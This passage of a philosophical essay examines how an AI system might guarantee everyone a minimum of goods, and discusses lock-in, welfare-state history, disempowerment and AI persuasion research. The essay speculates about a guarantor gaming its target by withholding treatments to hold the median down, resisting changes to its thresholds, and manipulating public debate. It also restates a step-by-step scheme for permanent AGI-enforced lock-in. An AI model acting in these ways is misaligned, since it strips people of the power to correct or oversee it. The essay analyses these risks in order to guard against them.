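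The minimum could stay fixed, follow what other people have, or follow what has become possible. Timmer calls a threshold absolute if it does not depend on how much others have, and relative if it does. A rising threshold here means one that depends on what the guarantor could secure for everyone, whether or not anyone has it yet. Doyal and Gough's standard, the best results that any country has achieved, is close to this.

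Healthy life is a good test because we can count it in years and it has no known upper limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the absolute threshold is 60 healthy years, the relative threshold is 80 per cent of the median, and the rising threshold is 80 per cent of what the guarantor could secure for everyone.

| Situation | Median | Possible for everyone | Absolute | Relative | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
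| Today | 70 | 75 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| New treatments exist, but few people have them | 80 | 120 | 60 | 64 | 96 |
| Most people have them | 120 | 150 | 60 | 96 | 120 |
| A disaster | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 48 |

The absolute threshold works best in the disaster, when most people fall below it and the guarantor has to treat this as an emergency. By the relative standard, someone with 45 healthy years has enough because others are doing badly too. But in the third situation, the absolute threshold lets the guarantor ignore a woman who becomes frail at 61 while her friends expect another sixty good years. Her life is as long as her grandmother's was, but it is still a bad outcome by the standards of her own time, when people may train for a second career at 70 and raise children at 80.

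A relative threshold includes her, but it is a dangerous instruction to give a powerful system. Instead of helping the people at the bottom, the system could withhold treatments from everybody else to keep the median down. A designer could forbid this only if they anticipated it.

A rising threshold doesn't reward holding people back in the same way, because it depends on what is possible rather than on what people have. But the guarantor may never finish, and each treatment it discovers raises the threshold it must meet, which gives it a reason to stop looking for more. What counts as possible is also unclear. Healthy lives of 120 years might be possible only if a society gave up most of its art, travel and leisure, and a threshold set at that figure would leave little for anything else people care about.

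A reasonable arrangement would combine an absolute threshold with a higher one that people could raise over time. The guarantor would never let the absolute threshold fall, whatever happened to everyone else. People would review the higher threshold from time to time in light of what had become possible, and they should consider both whether a higher level is feasible and what it would demand of them. If 120 healthy years required only a pill that anyone could refuse, there would be little reason not to guarantee them. If they required a strict diet from childhood and a ban on anything risky, guaranteeing 80 might be enough.

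This partly resolves the dilemma between low and high thresholds. A high threshold threatens choice only when it is expensive or when providing it restricts how people live. The guarantor can therefore set high minimums for medicine, food and schooling, and lower ones for things like safe streets and clean air, where each improvement may mean another rule for everybody. Tove and Ruth would probably set these minimums differently, but they would at least be disagreeing about how they want to live, which they are better placed to judge than the system is.

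## Whether a guaranteed minimum avoids lock-in

People can correct a badly chosen threshold only if the guarantor keeps accepting corrections. When a state has refused, people have usually been able to wait for it to change. Officials retire and die, their successors have other ideas, and elections and wars replace whole governments. An advanced AI system might remove most of these sources of change. A minimum that it enforced could then last for thousands of years, even if nobody still supported it.

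### How AI could make a rule last

In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how lock-in could happen. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can.) The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument and adds mechanisms of his own in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to such AI.

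Suppose that one country, company or alliance becomes far more powerful than all the others and wants to keep a constitution in force for ever. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes every military and police robot obey the constitution, and watches for anyone trying to build robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
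4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A court's interpretation of an old text changes as new judges join, but the original AGI would keep interpreting it the same way. Two rival countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty, if each could check that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty.

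People and their values could become more permanent too. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Governments and parents might also choose the preferences of the next generation, many of whom could be AI systems. A dictator would not need to spy on anyone, because nobody would want to rebel. People might even alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. Outside shocks might also become rarer. Once inventors had discovered nearly everything, no new technology would upset the existing order. If territory became much easier to defend than to attack, no conqueror would overthrow it.

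Rulers don't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a case in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, they have a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven, which add up to 1,270 years, but they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If they instead halve the risk each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

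More generally, if h(t) is the arrangement's risk of ending per unit of time at time t, given that it has lasted until then, the chance that it lasts until t is S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds). It has a nonzero chance of lasting forever only if the integral of h over all future time is finite, which roughly requires h(t) to fall faster than 1/t.

A guaranteed minimum can go unchanged for a long time without being locked in. If people review it every twenty years, with a 5 per cent chance of changing it at each review, it has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years unchanged. Lock-in becomes a danger when each review is less likely than the last to change anything.

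How seriously to take lock-in is debatable. Holden Karnofsky, who thinks this may be the most important century in history, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his colleagues give a much fuller account, but it assumes that someone can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which developers cannot yet do reliably. MacAskill claims only that lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely within our lifetimes.

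### Five things that could become permanent

A floor and a maximization target could each make several different things permanent.

| What could become permanent | Under a floor | Under a maximization target |
|---|---|---|
| The list of goods | A missing good has no guarantee, but people can pursue it with whatever else they have | A missing good counts for nothing, so the system has a reason to spend its resources on something else |
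| How much of each good | Thresholds, which matter mainly to people near or below them | Rates of exchange between goods, which affect every decision |
| The guarantor | It needs enough power to prevent shortfalls | More power nearly always helps |
| Leaving the rest alone | A lasting limit on what the guarantor may do | There is no such rule |
| How people amend the arrangement | This depends on the guarantor's exact instructions | The system has a reason to resist any change to its list |

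A guaranteed minimum is best at avoiding lock-in of mistakes in the list of goods. If the list leaves out beauty, the minimum guarantees it to nobody, but Ruth can still carve with her own time and stone. A maximizing system with the same list would try to redirect both to goods on the list. Permanent thresholds are also less harmful than permanent rates for trading one good against another. A guarantee of 60 healthy years might seem too low in three centuries, but it would not stop anyone from living longer.

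The advantage is much smaller when it comes to the guarantor, because a short list of goods may need one almost as powerful as a long list would. Someone who wants to enforce a single rule everywhere and forever still has to control the armies and police forces that might break it, and whoever controls those can easily add another rule. MacAskill warns that a world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, and that these could lead to much more thorough lock-in. He doesn't explain how, but the most likely way seems to be that whoever enforces those norms adds more.

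A guarantor that makes sure everyone has enough and leaves everything else alone protects personal choice, but it could also allow lock-in. MacAskill thinks it possible that the first groups to settle other star systems could hold them indefinitely. If so, a guarantor that could never touch anything above the minimum would leave those groups in possession forever. Later generations might find that appalling and have no way to change it. The rule should therefore stop the guarantor from interfering on its own initiative, but still allow people to decide together to change what lies above the minimum.

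Whether people can amend the arrangement depends on the wording of the guarantor's task. A system told to keep everyone above today's thresholds forever has a reason to resist people who want to lower them, even if those people are right. Telling the system to secure whatever thresholds are currently in force removes that reason, but it might still try to persuade people to adopt thresholds that are easy to meet. The rule of honesty that Kazeev and Phan defend would therefore have to cover the guarantor's part in public debate as well.

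### Secure for whom, and for how long

A minimum that the guarantor could withdraw next week would be worth very little. Vasanti was in roughly that position when she depended on her brothers' loan. So a guarantee is worth having because it resists change. But lock-in is resistance to change, so making the minimum more secure seems to make it harder to correct.

Part of this conflict disappears because people need protection from only some kinds of change. Ruth needs to know that the guarantor will keep its promise and that nobody will cancel her treatment without warning, but not that the same treatment will be on the list in five hundred years. A guarantor could therefore keep strictly to the current minimum while letting people change it slowly and openly, with long notice for anyone who would lose by the change.

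This works because a human life is short compared with the centuries over which lock-in is a worry. If people stopped ageing, Ruth could reasonably want her treatment for the rest of her life, and that would mean for ever. A promise never to take anything away from its present holders would then be permanent. MacAskill suggests that, over long enough periods, we should treat a person's future self as a different person. That would allow the promise to be revised, but an immortal Ruth might not see why this should make her lose her treatment.

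Even with ordinary lifespans, some people are most afraid of lawful, well-publicized change. A despised minority may expect the majority to vote away the minority's share of the minimum after a fair debate. Long notice does not help such people much, and they have the best reason to want part of the minimum made impossible for anyone to change.

### A minimum with an old idea of marriage

Britain's post-war welfare state grew out of the economist William Beveridge's *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (1942), which proposed a national minimum that would leave people "room and encouragement" to provide more for themselves and their families. The report divided the population into six classes with different needs, one of which was housewives.

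Beveridge meant his treatment of married women partly as a mark of respect. In *Married Women Change 6*, a part of the same report, he objected to officials counting housewives as unoccupied, because the nation could not continue without their unpaid work. He wanted to treat a husband and wife as a team and denied that this made her his dependant. But a wife's retirement pension and widow's benefit came from her husband's contributions, and when she married she lost any right to unemployment or disability benefit that she had earned while single. If she had a paid job, she could choose to pay no contributions and receive neither benefit, or pay and receive two thirds of the normal rate. Beveridge reasoned that she needed less because her husband provided her home. He was more generous about childbirth, proposing 13 weeks of benefit at one and a half times the normal rate.

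Beveridge's plan suited the facts as he knew them. At the 1931 census, more than seven out of eight wives of working age had no paid work. He left the rates of benefit open to amendment but called six principles fundamental. One of these was classification, which put wives in a separate class and aged much worse than the rates did.

A married woman's option to pay reduced contributions lasted from 1948 to 1977, although Parliament could have changed it at any time by an ordinary vote. By the time Parliament debated abolishing it, half the women at work were married. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, a supporter of abolition argued that women increasingly wanted financial independence. The Opposition replied that three million working women wanted to keep the option. That claim does not seem to be based on a survey, but it is plausible. The women had planned their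 budgets around lower contributions, and many may have preferred the money now to a pension later.

The government closed the reduced-rate contribution option to newcomers on 11 May 1977 but let married women who had already chosen it carry on. According to the official guidance in *NIM30028*, a woman lost the option if she then went two years in a row without paying any contributions. From April 1978, married women were to get the same personal rate of sickness benefit as everyone else (Hansard, 1978). Even so, a minister later told Parliament that about 60,000 women in 1990–91 could have been paying more at the "reduced" rate than they would have at the full rate (Hansard). The government did not end this until April 1999.

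It thus took half a century to undo one assumption in Beveridge's plan, even though nobody had tried to make the plan permanent. An AGI enforcing the six principles, and using Beveridge's report to interpret them, might never have undone it. The mistake was in how wives received the minimum, much of which came through their husbands, rather than in the list of goods or the thresholds. A guarantor that owes the minimum to each person separately can avoid this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has noticed yet.

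### A principle that nobody may amend

Germany's constitution takes nearly the opposite approach to what is permanent and what can change. A two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament can amend most of it, and, as Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Inviolable* notes, parliament has done so many times since 1949. But Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* forbids amendments to the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, and Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social state. Because the Federal Constitutional Court derived the right to a minimum from those two articles, parliament may change the amount of the benefit but cannot abolish the right.

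The dignity clause in Germany's 1949 constitution is a good model for a guarantor because the permanent part is short and vague, which leaves the details open. Nobody in 1949 had to predict what children would need for school in 2010. The clause also still applies when a large majority wants to remove it, which is when a despised minority needs it most.

But the permanent words have stayed acceptable partly because their interpretation has changed. In 1957, the same court upheld the law that made sex between men a crime. Hardly any German lawyer today would consider that law constitutional. If the judges of 1957 could have checked every later ruling, as the original AGI could, they would have preserved their prejudices along with their principles. An AI guarantor should therefore leave the interpretation of a permanent principle to living people, who can disagree with earlier readings of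 it.

Germans also have a way out, at least in law, because the Basic Law lapses under Article 146 when they freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers dispute whether the new constitution could drop the protection of dignity. If a guarantor controlled the army, such a decision would take effect only if the guarantor accepted it, and it is hard to be sure in advance that it would.

### Expiry, revision, procedure and exit

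In a Forethought essay on how to make the future better, MacAskill proposes making commitments explicitly temporary. Any major new law or institution would lapse after, say, twenty years unless people renewed it. Thomas Jefferson similarly told Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill adds that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This makes sense if AI systems think much faster than people, since a great deal could then happen between reviews scheduled years apart.

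His best example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project because the first agreements were temporary. They might also be more willing to accept an AI guarantor if the initial agreement were temporary.

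Expiry is riskier for a minimum than for a satellite network. If parliament misses the deadline, or a minority blocks renewal to win a concession on something else, people could go hungry. MacAskill himself worries that groups would spend huge resources fighting for influence whenever renewal was due. A better version would let the guarantor's powers expire while people's entitlements continued until somebody deliberately changed them. Someone else would then have to be able to take over the work, or nobody would dare to let the guarantor's powers lapse.

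Another remedy is to give the people affected the main say in revising the minimum. But the married women's option shows how hard it can be to decide who those people are. If three million women wanted to keep the option, a vote among them would have preserved it. But the option also affected other contributors, who paid more because of it, and girls still at school, who had not yet chosen. Closing it to newcomers was a reasonable compromise between these groups. Revision by those affected would also fail if the guarantor could shape their preferences, since they would then approve of whatever it had given them.

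A constitution might instead protect only the procedure, such as free speech, fair elections and the right to propose amendments, and leave the list and thresholds open. Nussbaum takes a similar approach to her own list, which she calls revisable, although some freedoms have a permanent place on it. However, people cannot take much part in politics if they are starving or cannot read, so protecting the procedure properly also requires guaranteeing some food and schooling. Procedures can also become outdated. One vote per person is a good rule now, but once people could copy themselves, whoever made the most copies would win elections, and a society that had made the rule permanent could not fix it.

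People could also live in communities with different minimums and move between them. The whole world wouldn't have to agree on whether the minimum should include play or beauty, and each community could learn from the others' mistakes. But leaving is hard for someone with a sick parent, and harder for a child whose parents want to stay. Another community also has to let the newcomer in. Some authority would have to guarantee that people could leave any community and have somewhere to go, and everyone would then depend on that authority without being able to leave it.

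Of these remedies, regular expiry seems best for the guarantor's powers, which are the most dangerous part to make permanent. Slow revision suits thresholds, and exit helps most with disputes over the list of goods. The procedure is also worth protecting, as long as people can still repair it, perhaps by a large majority in two votes several years apart.

### Goods for a society that has not chosen its destination

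In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill also suggests that instead of a finished society, we aim for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but gets a good education to keep her options open. He thinks designing a utopia is a mistake, because past utopias now look horrible. But he also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Karl Popper recommended, gives too little guidance when superintelligence raises many huge problems at once.

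Rawls described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill extends the idea to societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its members want. His provisional list contains material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well, including keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

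This is Doyal and Gough's argument for basic needs, applied to whole societies. It is very plausible for avoiding war and catastrophe, since hardly any plan for the future could be carried out after a nuclear war. It is less plausible for abundance and technology. The Amish choose to do without much technology, and some environmentalists want a society that consumes much less, so abundance could make the future they want harder to reach.

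In one respect, the list is more partisan than a list for individuals, because nobody can opt out of a whole society's technological development. If that development makes old skills worthless or fills the sky with satellites, it does so for everyone. Tove, by contrast, can refuse a rescue beacon without taking anyone else's away.

A society could also have every item on the list while some of its members went hungry, because abundance refers to the society's total resources. Those people would have little say in which future their society chose. A guaranteed minimum for each person could therefore be part of a viatopia, and would make it more likely that everyone had a real say in the choice.

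MacAskill's conditions include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. So a society that wants to keep its options open still has to decide how firmly to protect the institutions that keep them open. A guaranteed minimum raises the same conflict between security and revision.

### Minimums that perhaps should last for ever

Some people will think this worry about permanence goes too far, because they would gladly make freedom from torture permanent and would not want future generations to reconsider it every twenty years. MacAskill notes in his essay on Forethought's site that refusing to lock in your values can seem reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. He also notes that a fascist would reason the same way about communism or liberal democracy, so this argument cannot justify locking in whatever one happens to believe.

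A ban on torture is a better candidate for permanence than most guarantees. We might well discover that we had set the threshold for schooling too high, or left something off the list of guaranteed goods, but it is very hard to imagine learning that people should be free to torture one another. People would also lose little if a permanent ban turned out to be slightly too strict, whereas a permanent regime that tortured its enemies would be among the worst things that could happen.

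People agree more widely that torture is wrong than on what counts as torture. Many people who oppose it disagree about whether long solitary confinement qualifies, and few people in the eighteenth century would have included flogging. A ban that kept today's definition forever might leave out practices that our descendants will find just as cruel, or beings such as AI systems whose suffering we don't yet understand. One answer is to let people widen the ban but never narrow it. This is safer than a fixed definition, but if a majority widened the ban to cover boxing or painful religious fasts, nobody could ever reverse the decision.

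The risk of lock-in also depends on whom a permanent ban binds. To ensure that nobody anywhere ever tortures anyone, a guarantor would have to watch every private place forever, and that power would be very hard to take back. A rule that the guarantor itself must never torture anyone requires no such power, because the guarantor can keep it by refusing, whoever gives the order. Limits on the guarantor's own conduct are therefore the safest part of a minimum to make unamendable. People would still need laws and courts to protect them from one another, but they could keep changing those.

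## Whether choice above the minimum is free

Suppose the guarantor brings everyone up to the minimum, tortures nobody and leaves the rest to personal choice. People can then live as they like only if they have the means to choose and nobody else controls what they can get or what they want.

### Who owns the surplus

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone in the world $40,000 a year. With 7.6 billion people, that economy would produce about six quadrillion dollars a year, 50 to 75 times the world's output in 2017. This is a thought experiment that assumes superintelligence.

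If everyone shared the other 95 per cent equally, each person would get another $760,000 a year. If ten thousand people owned all of it, they would each get nearly $580 billion a year, and everyone else would live on $40,000. The minimum is the same in both cases, but Ruth would have far more to choose from in the first.

The second world is extreme, but Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons to expect wealth to become more concentrated. Income from property is less evenly spread than wages, and AI that replaces workers would shift income from wages to property. Whoever first built a superintelligence might gain a decisive lead. Rulers with automated police and surveillance would no longer need the public's support, so they could keep more for themselves.

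They also argue that in a very rich world, it matters most that the generous share is not zero. If a tenth of a per cent of a state's output could give everyone on earth an excellent life, it might not matter much whether the state gave that or ten times as much. This is plausible if we care only about the minimum, but less so if we also care who runs things, since whoever keeps the rest can decide what gets built, where, and for whom.

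Two of their other arguments support sharing more than the minimum. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence going wrong, so she should in fairness get a corresponding share of the benefits. And most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten people's lives. So while nobody knows who will end up in control, people have good reason to agree to distribute both wealth and power widely. The second argument gets weaker as the likely winners become easier to identify, because those winners have less to gain from such an agreement.

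Equal shares are the obvious starting point for a division. Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction. Each bids with the same number of clamshells, and the auction continues until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. In such an auction, Ruth could bid for stone and Tove for mountain huts.

Equal shares at the start will not stay equal if some people invest well and others gamble. Robeyns coined the name "limitarianism" for the view that there is an upper limit to how much anyone may have. Hickey thinks people who support a minimum should support a limit too. A limit lets them say that the gap between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, while the gap between $15,000 and $1,000,000 does. It also suggests who should pay for the minimum. Robeyns meant her limit for today's unjust world, where many people lack necessities,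 so in a world of plenty it would need another justification. The best justification is probably that very large fortunes buy power over other people.

### Goods that abundance cannot multiply

Some goods are positional, meaning their value to you depends on how your share compares with other people's. Others are limited in number. Suppose twelve houses in Tove's valley overlook the lake. If everyone becomes ten times richer, everyone can bid ten times as much, and the same twelve households will probably get the houses. Hickey expects competition for status and positional goods to outpace whatever technology can supply.

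People's choices also conflict in shared places. Tove may want a silent summit, while a thousand other visitors would each like to arrive by helicopter. She can refuse to fly, but the summit will be silent only if the others don't fly either.

People's choices have always conflicted over crowded beaches and good addresses, and nobody concludes that personal choice is an illusion. People manage these conflicts with property rules, lotteries, planning laws and votes. They also want different things, so someone who cares mainly about chess tournaments need not mind who gets the lake houses. But people still have to decide about the helicopters together. Equal budgets would help with the houses, because the winning bid would then depend on how much someone wanted the view rather than how rich they were.

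Having children is a harder case, since it seems to be a very personal choice. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could be copied quickly and cheaply. If such minds counted as people, a guarantor would owe each of them the minimum. If one mind was copied and the total doubled every month, there would be 4,096 minds after a year, and even a very rich society could not support that growth for long. One solution they suggest is to require anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough to support it. This restricts what people may do with their own share, but without a rule like this, a few people could use up everyone's share.

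### Enough of everything, at someone's mercy

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson complained that philosophers had become preoccupied with compensating people for bad luck. She thought the point of equality was to end oppression and let people live together as equals. On her view, everyone is entitled for life to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and take part in society as equal citizens. She was less troubled by differences in income above that level, as long as strong barriers kept people from buying status and political influence.

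The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, a condition he calls non-domination. His account explains what is wrong with some relationships even when nobody is suffering. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

Ruth could be in a similar position if a single company owned the guarantor and the company's owner could cut her off whenever he liked. Even if the company had always given her good treatment, a clean studio and a decent income, she would have a reason to stay on good terms with him. She might decide not to carve an unflattering portrait of him, even though he had never threatened her.

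Nussbaum could say that Ruth is below a threshold after all, since Nussbaum's list includes taking part in politics, and people must be able to count on their capabilities. This answer is good but incomplete, and it is a reason to prefer her list to one that covers only food, health and shelter. Each person can have a right to vote even if the people together don't control the guarantor. For example, Nussbaum's test of equal votes would be met if everyone in Ruth's town had one vote, in fair elections, for a council with no authority over the guarantor.

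People need political control even over a guarantor that has never failed them, because nobody can be sure that it never will, and control is how they would correct it. Someone who values political power only for its results, as Arneson does, can accept this reason. Anderson adds that people who have what they need only because someone else allows it are that person's inferiors, however comfortable they are. I do not think one has to accept Anderson's claim to want political control.

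Political freedoms therefore belong on the list, and people's joint control over the guarantor needs a separate rule. That control must also be limited so that it does not leave an unpopular minority at the majority's mercy.

### Losing the power to change things

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to labour. If AI systems did nearly all the work, states and firms could neglect people without harming themselves. Governments funded by oil already depend less on their citizens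 and so are freer to ignore them.

A guaranteed minimum could make choice above it less free. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government needs its citizens' cooperation when it taxes them, but citizens depend on the government when it hands out wealth that AI has produced. Redistribution therefore solves the economic problem in a way that gives the state economic leverage over everybody.

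"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their influence. A guarantor that does its job prevents the first but not the second, and people who are comfortable may be slow to notice that they are losing influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story treats people as onlookers. The story includes feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down. People have organized against disruptive technology before, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike was partly over AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

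Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, but it is less clear whether resistance would work. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them. A secure minimum would let people strike for as long as they liked, but striking would give them no leverage if nobody needed their work. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, and under a guaranteed minimum that could be nearly everyone.

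Other sceptics accept part of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, a constraint that would disappear once AI replaced their labour. A common reply is that people could own shares in the AI economy and have AI systems invest for them, which would give them income that did not depend on a government's generosity. This would help a good deal, and is another reason to give people a share of the surplus. But they would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and without wages to fall back on, they would have more to lose if the state stopped doing so.

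People also seem unlikely to give up their influence if their own AI systems warn them and do what they ask, but systems working for a ministry or a company may serve that institution's interests instead. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would speak for individuals, faster democratic procedures and human oversight of important decisions. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. Their argument shows that people could have everything on the list and still become unable to change the list, though it does not show that disempowerment is likely.

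### Advice that changes what people want

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system how to spend her share of the surplus. If the system can talk her into almost anything, she isn't really the one making the choice.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

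| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

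The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less than quantity. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

But five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When people had another chance to donate about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

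These results only partly apply to everyday advice. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas an ordinary adviser may not be trying to. The topics were public policies, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Ruth knows a lot about carving and her own lungs, so she may be harder to persuade on those subjects than on tax policy. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger.

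Other differences could make everyday advice more powerful. People may consult the same adviser every day for years, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading. They may trust it more than they would trust a stranger. It can also influence them without arguing, by leaving out some of their options. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that an AI system can shift opinions when someone tells it to, but much weaker evidence that ordinary advice already determines how people live.

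Friends, priests and advertisers influence people too, and a choice does not stop being yours because someone gave you advice. It matters more whose aims the adviser serves and whether you can find out. A guarantor has its own reasons to want people to be satisfied with little, so it should not also be their adviser. Competing advisers would help, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to it. For example, advisers built on the same company's model might all leave out the same option.

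### What people did with a secure income

Some people who worry about free choice above a minimum fear that people with a secure income will waste it or stop doing anything. The research organization OpenResearch tested part of this in Texas and Illinois. For three years from late 2020, it gave $1,000 a month without conditions to 1,000 people on low incomes, chosen at random, and $50 a month to another 2,000 people for comparison. All participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined.

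In a 2024 working paper, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by about two percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, roughly an eighth of what they received. Their leisure time increased more than any other use of their time. They did not end up in noticeably better jobs, contrary to the hope that security would let people hold out for better work.

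OpenResearch also found that recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to other people. Most of them seem to have used the money much as anyone would, to live a little more comfortably. This is evidence against having the guarantor manage people's spending.

The study is much weaker evidence about a world of abundance. The payments were temporary, and recipients knew when they would end, so giving up a job for good would have been risky. Nearly everyone around them still worked. If AI did most of the work, people could not fall back on a job, and those who now find friends and a sense of purpose at work would have to look elsewhere. The study also could not test the difficulties about power, because a thousand households spread across two states were too few to bid up rents for everyone else, and they did not depend on OpenResearch for life.

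### Rules that would make the choice real

Leaving everything above the minimum to choice requires some rules about ownership. Each person needs a regular share of the surplus to spend as they like, and they should not be able to sell their right to future shares. Otherwise a few buyers could end up owning everyone else's future income, leaving the sellers with only the minimum. Anyone who creates a new person would have to provide for them. There should also be barriers to turning a large fortune into political power, and an upper limit on wealth if those barriers fail.

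When people's choices conflict, they need fair ways to decide together. They could use equal budgets or lotteries to allocate the lake houses, and the people who use the mountain could vote on the helicopters. The vote would give Tove a say, even if she lost.

People must also be able to overrule or replace the guarantor, and no owner or official should be able to withdraw anyone's minimum at will. A power that has never been used may fail when people need it. They could test it by handing part of the guarantor's work to someone else every few years, perhaps one town's food supply for a month. This would be inconvenient and sometimes make the service worse, but it would show whether people could still take control and keep some of them practiced at doing the work.

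Advisers need to be independent of the guarantor and open about who instructs them and what they may not discuss. People should be able to switch to an adviser built by someone else, or ask for a slower conversation with fewer claims to check. If Ruth's adviser recommends selling her studio, she should be able to find out whether the guarantor or a buyer influenced that advice.
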